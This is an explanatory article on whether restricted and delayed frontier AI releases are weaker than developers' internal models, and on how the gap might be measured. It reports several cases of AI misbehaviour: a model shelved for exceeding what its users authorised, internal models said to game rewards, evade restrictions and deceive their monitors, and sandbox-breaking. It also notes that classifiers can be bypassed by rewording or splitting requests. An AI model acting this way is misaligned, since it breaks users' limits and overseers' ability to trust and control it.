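# Are restricted and delayed releases of frontier AI models really weaker, and can the gap be measured?

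## What it means for a released model to be weaker

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. Companies that build these models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, do not always sell the public their best one. They may keep a model inside the company (an internal model), offer it only to vetted users (a restricted release, often called trusted access), or sell it widely with some abilities blocked, removed or reduced (a capability-limited release). In 2019, OpenAI held back a text generator called GPT-2. By November 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic were selling a general model while reserving a more permissive or more specialised version for vetted customers.

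Whether the public version is weaker depends on what one compares with what, and most confusion on the subject starts with the word "model".

### Weights and systems

A trained language model is a file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts those numbers until the model predicts text well. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gives a simplified account of how developers build a model. They first train a predictor on a very large body of data (pretraining). They then use prompting, finetuning (further training on chosen examples) or reinforcement learning (training by reward) to draw out its latent abilities. Pachocki calls this second step elicitation. Testers use the word more broadly, for all the work of getting a model to show what it can do, whether by prompting, tools, more computing time or further training.

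Training after pretraining can matter a great deal. Pachocki's post includes a chart of how well OpenAI's successive models predict text. In his blog commentary *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz reads the chart as showing that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on this measure, though they are almost three years apart. If he is right, most of what OpenAI's users gained in those years came from training after pretraining. He mentions a concern that a change in how the models split up text may distort the chart. Still, poor elicitation can cause a poor test result as easily as poor weights can.

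Most people use a model through a product, and the weights are only one part of that product. A classifier, which is a separate AI system, may screen the request or the answer and stop the main model from responding. Some products have a weaker model answer the flagged request instead. The product also includes a harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions during a task. OpenAI called the document published with its downloadable gpt-oss models a model card rather than a system card, because other people would be building the systems. Some of them would need to add their own safeguards to match the protections in OpenAI's products.

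A model's output can also depend on how much computing time it uses. Reasoning models can produce a long internal chain of thought before they answer, as OpenAI explains in its system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and customers can often choose how much of this to pay for. Simon Willison (2026), a developer who asks each new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, reported that the same model, GPT-6.2 Astra, produced one drawing for 11.55 cents at the "high" setting and another for 88.71 cents at "max". The more expensive pelican had layered feathers and a red scarf.

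### The ladder of access

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts releases from 2018 to 2022 into six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud-based or API, downloadable, and fully open. Outsiders may not even know that a fully closed system exists. A hosted system runs on the developer's servers behind a simple interface, while an API lets other people's programs query the model and sometimes finetune it. A downloadable release includes the weights but may leave out other parts, such as the training data, while a fully open release includes everything.

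Solaiman mainly argues that each step toward openness makes outside audits and research easier but misuse harder to control. She treats gating, which means admitting only selected people, as a separate choice that can apply at several levels of openness. She thinks it is unreliable for downloadable models because users can pass the weights on. Stability AI tried to stage the release of its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 by opening a hosted version first, but the weights leaked 12 days later.

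Her gradient orders releases by how much of the system outsiders can access. To judge weakness, it also helps to order them by who has access, because each group can test different things. This second ordering has five levels.

The lowest level of release is internal use. Mowshowitz writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Anthropic uses a model known as "Model 4" internally, while the version it released that November is a variant of "Model 3". He considers the two reasonably close in capability.

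Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the model underlying Claude Mythos 5.2 before release. METR, an independent organisation that measures AI capabilities, also tested it before release. According to the account Mowshowitz quotes, the version METR received was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released, so a tester's results may not apply to the released model.

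OpenAI limits GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding exploitable software flaws and developing fixes, to vetted partners. It announced the model in *GPT‑6 Cyber* on 5 November 2026. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*, selected customers of Daybreak Red, OpenAI's access tier for authorised attack work, got it first, and the tier's other approved customers were to follow within weeks. GPT-6.2 Astra is available to the paying public and costs $8 per million input tokens (pieces of text) and $40 per million output tokens, according to Willison's listing. Open-weight models such as gpt-oss are the least restricted, since anyone can download, run and modify them. OpenAI warned that determined attackers could finetune these models to get past their refusals and that it would have no way to revoke access.

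Models released with wider access are usually less powerful. Among the releases Solaiman charted, language models with fewer than six billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) tended to be open, while more powerful models tended to be closed, especially those from large companies.

### Four ways to be inferior

The public may simply get the model later. In June 2026, for example, OpenAI opened a limited preview of its GPT-5.6 series, with general availability planned to follow (*Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, 2026). To measure the delay, an outsider would need to know when the developer first had a model with a given level of ability and when the public got it. Developers usually keep the first date private, though the second is easy to find. The outsider would also need scores from both dates to confirm that the developer did not change the model in between.

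The released model may also be weaker because it is a smaller, cheaper one. OpenAI's range, from smallest to largest, is Luna, Terra, Sol and Astra. Ted Sanders of OpenAI, quoted by Willison, says that bigger models generally perform better, cost more per token and recall obscure facts better, although no fixed order holds for every task. He says Terra probably beats the larger Sol and Astra at technical communication. Measuring this gap requires running both models on the same tasks, at equal effort and again at equal cost. Outsiders can do that when both models are on sale, but not when the larger one is internal.

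A release can also have the same weights as the stronger version but use a classifier to block or reroute some requests. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), for example, describes Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 as one underlying model. An outsider then has to find out how many requests in a given field the classifier stops, how many of those were harmless, how well the fallback model handles them, and whether rewording a request or splitting it into innocent-looking parts gets it through. An average over all tasks will hide most of this, because the degree of weakness can vary by field. A release may block nothing in accounting and nearly everything in exploit writing.

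Finally, the developer may have trained an ability out of the weights. A low score is poor evidence of that, because a model that has lost an ability and one that has learned not to show it can give the same answers. A better test is to measure how many examples and how much further training it takes to restore the ability, compared with teaching it to a model that never had it. An outsider needs the weights, or at least a service that allows finetuning, to run this test.

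GPT-6 Cyber shows how these categories mix. It is a version of GPT-6 Astra with extra training for vulnerability research, available to vetted customers. OpenAI claims that it beats Astra on most cyber tasks "even when Astra does not refuse the request", according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), which cites CyberScoop's report. On OpenAI's account, then, lifting every block on Astra would not close the gap, because the extra training added capability to the vetted customers' model without anything having to be removed from the public one. An earlier model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI launched in April 2026, also combined fewer restrictions with new abilities, such as analysing compiled software without the source code, as Desmarais reported in *OpenAI unveils cybersecurity model with limited rollout days after Anthropic’s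 model*.

### The capability gap

The capability gap between two versions is the difference in their scores on the same tasks at a stated effort. If S(e) is the share of tasks that a version solves at effort e, the gap between versions A and B is

gap(e) = S_A(e) − S_B(e).

Effort covers the number of attempts, the computing time per answer, the harness, the skill of the prompting and any further training. A figure reported without these details means very little.

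The gap between two models depends on how many attempts each is allowed. Suppose that on a set of moderately hard tasks, internal model A succeeds in 50% of its attempts and public model B in 30%. With one attempt per task, the gap is 20 points. Now suppose each model gets ten attempts, and an automatic check recognises a correct answer. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts works is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A then solves 99.9% of the tasks and B 97.2%, so the gap shrinks to 2.7 points. On very hard tasks, where both models rarely succeed on a single attempt, allowing ten attempts widens the gap instead.

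| Invented case | One attempt per task | Many attempts per task |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate tasks: A succeeds in 50% of attempts, B in 30% | 50% against 30%, gap 20 points | Ten attempts: 99.9% against 97.2%, gap 2.7 |
| Very hard tasks: A 5%, B 1% | 5% against 1%, gap 4 points | Fifty attempts: 92.3% against 39.5%, gap 52.8 |
| Same weights, both 50%, but a classifier blocks a quarter of B's tasks | 50% against 37.5%, gap 12.5 points | Ten attempts: 99.9% against 74.9%, gap 25 |

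In the last row, extra attempts don't help B, because the classifier blocks the same tasks every time. A user who gets around the classifier eliminates the gap. Real attempts are also less independent than the formula assumes, because models tend to repeat their mistakes, so extra attempts help less than the table suggests.

"The same effort" could mean the same number of attempts or the same amount of money. GPT-6.2 Sol costs a quarter as much per token as GPT-6.2 Astra. If the invented model A were priced like Astra and B like Sol, and their answers were equally long, one attempt by A would cost as much as four by B. With four attempts, B would solve 76% of the moderate tasks, compared with 50% for A with one. A buyer with a fixed budget and a way to check the answers would therefore do better on these tasks with the weaker model.

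People often confuse three questions about a gap: whether it exists, whether it persists when someone with time, money and a motive tries hard to get the most out of the weaker model, and whether an outsider can verify it. A developer can be right that its public model scores lower but wrong that a capable attacker would be limited to that score. It can also be right about both when nobody is able to confirm it. OpenAI has asserted a gap for GPT-6 Cyber. The ExploitGym result reported by IBTimes Australia, 48.5% against 32.1%, compares it with an earlier restricted model, GPT-5.6 Cyber, so it does not measure the gap between GPT-6 Cyber and what the public can buy. The same article notes that independent verification is limited so far. A comparison on OpenAI's own benchmarks also does not settle how close a skilled team could bring Astra to GPT-6 Cyber with a better harness or more attempts.

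### GPT-2 and the first staged release

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a general text predictor that could continue a prompt with coherent paragraphs. It came in four sizes. OpenAI published the smallest, with 124 million parameters, that month, followed by the 355 million version in May, the 774 million version in August and the full model, with about 1.5 billion, in November. This is usually called a staged release, meaning a release in steps over time, by model size, group of users or set of features. The plan seems to have become more definite along the way. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the release, presents staging as the approach from February on, but MIT Technology Review wrote that August that OpenAI had at first withheld the full model, then revised its stance in May.

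OpenAI staged the release partly because it feared that people would use the larger models to generate fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abusive posts on social media. It also wanted time for its own staff to study each size before releasing the next, for other researchers to work on countermeasures, and for the public to get used to distrusting what it reads. It gave four research groups, at Cornell, the Middlebury Institute, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin, early access to the larger models, so these vetted partners had stronger models than the public could download. OpenAI picked the partners itself. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey from Stanford, identifies this as a weakness of staged releases in general, because auditors may fear losing access if they publish unflattering results. It proposes that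 a neutral "staged release board" choose them instead.

One of the partner studies measured something close to a capability gap. Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain of Politiwatch had each model except the smallest write 300 news stories from the opening sentence of a New York Times article about a seized North Korean cargo ship. Software cleaned up the stories, without human selection. For each model, 200 people each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, and the researchers combined the ratings into a credibility score from 1 to 10. The mean scores were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the full model. The difference between the two largest models was not statistically significant, though Kreps and McCain expected it would be with more respondents. OpenAI said in its post on the final release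 that the small increase made it more inclined to publish the full model.

Those ratings leave out the 124 million model, so they don't measure the widest gap, between what the public had in February and what OpenAI was holding back. They also depend on how much effort goes into choosing the outputs. In an earlier round, when people hand-picked the most readable stories, readers found the 355 million model's stories credible about 66% of the time. They found stories from both larger models credible about 75% of the time, statistically similar to real New York Times articles. One story from the 774 million model outscored everything from the full model. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that the selection hid differences among the poorer outputs.

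Their detection tests do cover the smallest model, and the measured gap again depends on how the models are tested. A simple detector distinguished GPT-2's text from human writing with 88% accuracy for the 124 million parameter model and 74% for the full model, where guessing would give 50%, so the full model's text was harder to detect by 14 points. When the researchers limited each model to its 40 most likely choices for the next word, accuracy rose to 97% and 93%, and the gap shrank to 4 points.

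In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" of GPT-2. On public forums it had found people discussing misuse, most of them with little technical understanding, but no working code and no campaigns. This finding is limited because, as OpenAI acknowledged, its monitoring could not detect well-resourced groups such as state agencies. OpenAI had also disclosed in August that it knew of more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, so the technology was no longer secret. The Middlebury team showed that finetuning could make GPT-2 produce consistent extremist propaganda.

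Nine months without observed misuse could mean that the delay worked, that the model was too unreliable to be worth misusing, or that misuse went unseen. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that the harms never materialised and suggests this was partly because alternatives existed. It also cites the engineer Chip Huyen, who doubted in 2019 that a staged release had been useful for work so easy to replicate, but thought it might set a precedent. For some years the precedent looked weak, because developers mostly added safeguards and then released their models. In April 2026, however, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners.

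People hold three views of restricted and delayed releases. Some think the gap is large, so withholding or limiting a model keeps important abilities out of general reach. Others think the restriction is a thin layer over the same model, and that a determined user can get through it. Still others suspect that claims of a stronger hidden model are partly marketing, as some researchers did earlier when they called the withholding of GPT-2 a publicity stunt.

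## What developers report about the models they keep back

Only the developer can compare its hidden model directly with its public one, so any estimate of the gap has to start from what developers choose to publish. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published figures on models the public could not use. OpenAI's measure how well its models predict text, while Anthropic's concern "Model 2", which its staff used heavily and which it did not plan to sell.

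### OpenAI's log-perplexity chart

The chart in Pachocki's post, which OpenAI published on 22 November 2026, plots the log-perplexity of its models since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. The calculation starts with a text that the model did not see in training, cut into tokens. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The tester looks up the probability p that it gave to the token that actually comes next, and takes −ln p as a penalty. The penalty is zero if the model was certain and right, and it grows quickly as p falls. Log-perplexity is the average penalty over all N tokens:

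L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N).

Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 90%, 50% and 10%. The penalties are 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, and their average, L, is 1.03. Calculating e^(−L) turns this average back into a probability of 36%, the geometric mean of the three. It is well below their ordinary average of 50% because the 10% token raises the average penalty so much.

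Pachocki gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. He says OpenAI had been giving its models open math problems for more than a year, and that the groundbreaking results began once it upgraded to a model at about 0.76. Extrapolating from recent progress, he expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

Soon afterward, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said in a statement reprinted by Mowshowitz that the company had tested MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's data, with OpenAI's permission. The model scored 0.819, which he described as roughly similar to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model (the model after pretraining only).

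| Model | Log-perplexity | Average (geometric mean) probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| MAI-2 Base (Microsoft) | 0.819 | 44% |
| OpenAI's model behind the mathematics results | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects new abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

The percentages assume natural logarithms, the usual convention for this measure. With base-2 logarithms, they would be 53% for GPT-4 and 59% for the mathematics model.

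The gain from 40% to 47% compounds with every token. Over a 100-token passage with average penalties, the model at 0.76 gives the actual text about 3.3 million times the probability that GPT-4 does. This doesn't make the model 3.3 million times as capable, but small differences on the chart can reflect large differences in how well a model has learned the patterns in a text.

The chart also includes a model that OpenAI has not released. Mowshowitz sees a huge leap from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2, the latest released generation, and a further gap to the next internal model. By OpenAI's own account, then, the company has a better predictor than the one behind its best public product. Pachocki does not name the model at 0.76 or say whether it was ever released, so we cannot work out from that figure alone how far ahead the unreleased model is.

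### What the number leaves out

Log-perplexity measures only the base model that pretraining produces. Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning does not lower the score, "even though it leads to a drastic increase in capabilities". As the previous section mentioned, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same score, but hardly anyone would consider them equally capable. So the capability gap between GPT-6.2 and the next model could be larger or smaller than the distance between them on the chart. The next model may not yet have had the later training that makes a model useful, or it may have had better later training than any model on sale.

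Pachocki defends the measure by arguing that later training mostly draws out what the model already gained in pretraining. If he is right, a better base model raises the limit on what anyone can elicit, even if its users see no benefit at first. Mowshowitz thinks the measure is useful but misses "at least half the picture". He also doubts that the mathematics results reveal much about cause. They came after the score fell to 0.76, but nearly everything else about OpenAI's models was improving too. Pachocki writes that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which score. The score may therefore indicate that a hidden model will do something new, but not what it will do.

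The test data raise other doubts. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes them as a fixed snapshot of company code that OpenAI kept out of training. Outsiders can't rerun the test without OpenAI's permission, and a model trained on more code could score better without improving at chemistry or law. Pachocki concedes that code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what OpenAI trained them on. He chose code because OpenAI relies most on those results. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI also admits that the dataset is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out.

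Comparisons between companies can also mislead because each company may cut text into tokens differently. Two models might predict a line of code equally well, each with a total penalty of 6. If one model's tokenizer (the software that does the cutting) splits the line into six tokens, its log-perplexity is 1.0. If the other's splits it into eight, its log-perplexity is 0.75, and it wrongly looks better. Suleyman suggests dividing the penalty by the text's length in bytes instead, which removes this distortion. His own figure avoids the problem because MAI-2 uses OpenAI's tokenizer.

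Tokenizer differences may distort comparisons even within OpenAI's own series, since the company switched tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the newer tokenizer produces longer tokens, each token is harder to predict, and the later models look worse than they should. The switch could then explain part of the flat stretch after GPT-4.

Even a perfect comparison would not settle how large a gap is, because nobody knows the lowest possible score. Some of any text is unpredictable, so even the best possible model would score above zero. If the floor were 0.60, OpenAI would have removed about half of the avoidable error between GPT-4 and the mathematics model (from 0.31 to 0.16). If it were 0.30, OpenAI would have removed only about a quarter (from 0.61 to 0.46). Pachocki expects that near the floor, smaller improvements in the score will bring larger leaps in intelligence.

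Google DeepMind researchers raised a simpler objection, according to PYMNTS, that a low score does not prove accuracy. They are right, because a model can predict a false sentence as well as a true one. But this matters more when the score is used as a general grade than when it is used to compare two OpenAI models on the same code. For that comparison, the chart is decent evidence that OpenAI's next base model is better than its last, though it is weak evidence of what customers are missing.

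### Anthropic's Model 2

Anthropic has published no comparable chart. Its *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the dangers of its own systems up to 15 July and came out on 14 August, describes two internal models. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Model 1 is broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest restricted models, and Model 2 is "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5".

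According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, Anthropic reported that Model 2 brought a "noticeable improvement" for many internal tasks, though a smaller one than the improvement from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview earlier in the year. Staff were using Mythos 5 and Model 2 heavily for coding, agentic work (long tasks that a model carries out alone) and generating data. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) opened by saying that the new model was superior.

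The two figures Mowshowitz reports give different impressions of how much better Model 2 was. On Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead. He equates that with about a month of progress. On a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for the older Mythos Preview.

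| Comparison with Model 2's 62.8% on the research test | Score | Model 2's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 54.8% | 8.0 points |
| Mythos 5 | 50.3% | 12.5 points |

Mythos 5 scored below its predecessor on the research test, so either the test is noisy or it measures something that general ability does not predict well. A lead of 8 or 12.5 points is therefore hard to interpret. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic did not try to give Model 2 a wide range of general skills, given its purpose, and that the index therefore understates the model, which would reconcile the figures.

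He also presumes that Model 2 is several releases ahead for internal purposes, because Anthropic chose the leap to Mythos Preview as its point of comparison. This inference is weak because Anthropic said only that the new improvement was smaller than that leap, which would also be true of a very small improvement.

Both sets of figures compare Model 2 with Mythos 5, which was itself restricted. The public had Fable 5, which was Mythos 5 behind classifiers, so the gap between Model 2 and what the public could use was the reported gap plus any capability the classifiers removed.

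New releases do not necessarily narrow the gap either. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, nine days after the period covered by the risk report ended. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the model as no more capable overall than Fable 5, which the public already had.

Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains and evaluates "many different exploratory versions of models that we don't intend to release", and that Model 2 was one of them. It did not say that the model was too dangerous to sell. Mowshowitz considers that a possible reason, along with a worry that a release would help competitors, but he also thinks Anthropic may have specialised the model for its own work. He points out that relatively few customers had adopted Fable 5, which would be a reason not to rush out a stronger model.

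The word "exploratory" understates how heavily Anthropic's staff use Model 2. Anthropic may have built it as an experiment with no product in mind and then found it useful, but either way the company had a better tool for its own research than its customers had for theirs. The public could still eventually get some of Model 2's abilities without using it, if Anthropic trains later models on data that Model 2 generates (a form of distillation, in which one model acquires abilities from another's outputs).

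According to the report, Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones because its most concrete task-based evaluations "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", as quoted by Axios. This happens when models solve nearly every task in a test. If Mythos 5 solved 98% of the tasks and Model 2 solved 99%, the measured gap would be one percentage point, even if Model 2 were much better at harder work. Anthropic then has to rely more on broader indices and on the judgement of people who use the model every day. Its claim of a "noticeable improvement" may well be right, but it gives outsiders little basis for measuring the gap.

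### A model held back for its conduct

A developer may hold back a model for reasons other than its capability. On 28 September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped plans for an October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope of what its users had authorised. This finding concerns the model's behaviour and does not show how its abilities compared with those of GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale.

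Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is not evidence that it was stronger than its predecessor, although people often assume that an unreleased model is the company's best. It may have been stronger, and its version number suggests that OpenAI meant it to be. But for anyone who needs an agent to stay within limits, a model that strays is arguably the worse product. The public also didn't wait very long for another upgrade, since Willison was already writing about the released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November.

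Conduct was also a major theme of an Axios report on 24 November, which drew on more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with discussions inside OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NDTV Profit's *'Will Be Able To Trick Us'*, Axios reported that both companies had unreleased models whose capabilities "significantly exceed" those of public systems. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes the unreleased models as "far more capable". Neither article supports the comparison with a score or a task, or names the models being compared.

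Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* and Yeni Şafak describe a "widening gap" between what the top systems can do and what humans can control. This differs from the capability gap between a hidden model and a public one, and it could grow while the capability gap shrank. All four outlets were retelling one investigation, so they do not corroborate each other.

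The sources worried mainly about training and oversight. A capable model trained with reinforcement learning can learn to get its reward by gaming the test or getting around its restrictions. Some of the most advanced internal systems also reportedly give deceptive explanations of their reasoning to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some employees thought these problems could be fixed, while others wanted their companies to stop training new models.

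Two dozen insiders are harder to dismiss than one, and they were describing problems their employers would probably prefer to keep quiet. But people who want a halt have a reason to stress how powerful the unreleased models are, and readers cannot tell which of the insiders had used them. Axios did point to some concrete events, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that an Anthropic mathematician presented with help from an unreleased Claude. According to Business Today, Axios also linked unreleased models to major safety incidents, including the hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

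According to these outlets, the companies did not dispute that they had stronger models. In its reply to Axios, Anthropic said that a model is not safe merely because it stays inside the company, and that it might delay or withhold releases even if this cost it business. It had also delayed pretraining a recent model to strengthen security, according to Business Today. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Both companies addressed the timing of releases without estimating the size of the gap.

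### How long the public waits

Delay is an imperfect substitute for the capability gap. Dates are easier to check than capabilities, but the record is incomplete, and the most important date, when a company began using the model internally, is usually missing. The table gives the earliest date by which public evidence shows that each model existed inside its company. Each model may have been in use for weeks or months before that.

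| Model | In internal use no later than | Announcement | Restricted release | General release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 26 March 2026 | 7 April | 7 April | None in this form; Fable 5 followed on 9 June |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Missing | 9 June | 9 June (Mythos 5) | 9 June (Fable 5) |
| Model 2 | 15 July | 14 August | None | None planned |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August | 7 August, as an upcoming model | 3 September | Exact day missing |
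| GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September | None | None | Shelved; GPT-6.2 Astra on sale by 17 November |

Mythos Preview has the fullest record because of a leak. Fortune (2026) found a draft of Anthropic's announcement, and the company confirmed on 26 March that it was testing the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview is dated 7 April. Anthropic then gave the model to cybersecurity firms through Project Glasswing so they could fix important software before attackers had the same help. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, calls Mythos Preview the first model since GPT-2 that its developer initially withheld entirely from the public.

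If the programme started on the card's date, the selected firms waited at least 12 days. The public waited another 63, until Anthropic announced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 together on 9 June, for a total of at least 75 days. Fable 5 was a new model with safeguards that Mythos Preview's users did not face. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, describes it as the way Anthropic found to release a "Mythos-class" model. So 75 days is the minimum wait for a model of that class with some subjects blocked. For those subjects, the wait was longer or had not ended.

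For Fable 5, there was no delay between restricted and general release, because Anthropic announced the two versions together. It is unknown how long the company had the underlying model before then.

OpenAI's record for GPT-6 Astra starts on 7 August, when Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* that the company had paused some internal work on the model. The first outside organisations got access 27 days later, on 3 September. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, promised access to paying ChatGPT users "over the coming days", so the public probably did not wait long after the restricted release. This record also lacks the date when staff first used the model.

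Model 2 had existed for at least 30 days when Anthropic disclosed it. By 17 November, 125 days after the end of the period the risk report covers, Willison was comparing GPT-6.2 Astra with the released Fable 5.2, the variant of Model 3. The numbering suggests but does not prove that Model 3 is at least as capable as Model 2. If it is, the public had a model as capable as Model 2 within roughly four months of the first date anyone can document for Model 2. Anthropic was using a Model 4 internally by then.

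The 2026 delays that can be calculated are mostly shorter than OpenAI's nine-month delay with GPT-2, but they are weak evidence that the gap itself has shrunk. If models are improving quickly, a company two months ahead may have a larger lead in capability than one nine months ahead in 2019. Most accounts also leave out the period when chosen testers have a model before its official release, and companies rarely publish when that access began. Willison mentions, for instance, that the developer Theo Browne tried GPT-6.2 Astra before release and sent OpenAI a letter of complaints about it.

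### How far to take a company's word

Developers have reasons to exaggerate what they are holding back, and sometimes to play it down. A statement is more credible when it works against the company's interests. OpenAI acknowledged that its chart gives competitors a clearer view of where it stands. Anthropic's admission about its tests weakens its own argument that Model 2 is safe, and in the same report it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models (models that act against their developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low". These disclosures deserve more trust than the claim in Anthropic's draft announcement, obtained by Fortune, that the model was "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities".

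METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assesses the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that deals with automated research. METR did not object to how Anthropic presented the evidence, but on that evidence alone it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of catastrophe was very low. It cited additional evidence that had emerged since the release of Opus 4.6. It also recommended that Anthropic survey more of its staff about their use of internal models, frame the questions differently and offer more finely graded answers. These surveys matter more now that Anthropic's task-based tests no longer show improvement.

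When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, Mowshowitz believed the company's claims about the model's abilities because Anthropic had shown some of the bugs it found and large technology and security firms were cooperating. He argued that false claims would have backfired quickly. This is a good argument for believing a company about a restricted release, because the partners can try the model on their own software. It supports claims about Model 2 much less, because no customer or partner could use that model. According to Mowshowitz, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, had the authority to request an outside review of the August report but had not done so.

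## Demonstrations by unreleased models, and what later shipped

A mathematician can check a proof without using the model that wrote it, and a programmer can check a reported software flaw the same way. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published such work from models that the public could not use, so readers could judge it without trusting a company's private test. But they could not tell how far the public models lagged behind without knowing what those models would have done with the same problems, computing time and human help.

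### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems in mathematics. The manuscripts outnumber the problems because some are companion arguments or alternative proofs. OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, credited an unnamed internal model that the company was still working to release. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. That would be about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems the model attempted.

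OpenAI supplied many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small program called the kernel does the checking by applying basic logical axioms. Leech and colleagues put the share of the 372 problems with a complete Lean proof at 42%, or about 156. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) gives the same percentage for the "main results", which may be a slightly different group.

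Human readers have to check the rest, and they soon found mistakes. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. By 10 October OpenAI had repaired 14 more, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level. Those 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but four days was not long enough for anyone to read most of the others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be right or fixable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

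Some of the papers are also very hard to read. Melissa Lee of Monash University, in an article republished as Superinteressante's *“Matematicalipse”?*, writes that a senior colleague could not follow the paper on one of his favourite problems. When she asked GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, about a prominent result, it dismissed the result as a serious hallucination. This is weak evidence against the proof, because a weaker model may be unable to follow it.

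Expert confirmation has been uneven. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said that a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a major problem in geometry, had simplified his work. But the proof had still not passed review in late November, and he did not know whether anyone understood it, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report.

A result about the Riemann zeta function is better supported. The points where this function equals zero, called its zeros, govern how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. OpenAI's manuscript proves that no zero has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, this rules out zeros in a quarter of the strip where mathematicians had been unable to exclude them. The proof has a computer-checked version in Lean, and an outsider repeated the check. Six weeks later, a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis confirmed the claim about the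 zeta function by a different method.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, states that all nontrivial zeros of the zeta function have a real part of 1/2. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge's announcement did not identify the version of Claude. The site's later article, *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), reports that it was an internal version.

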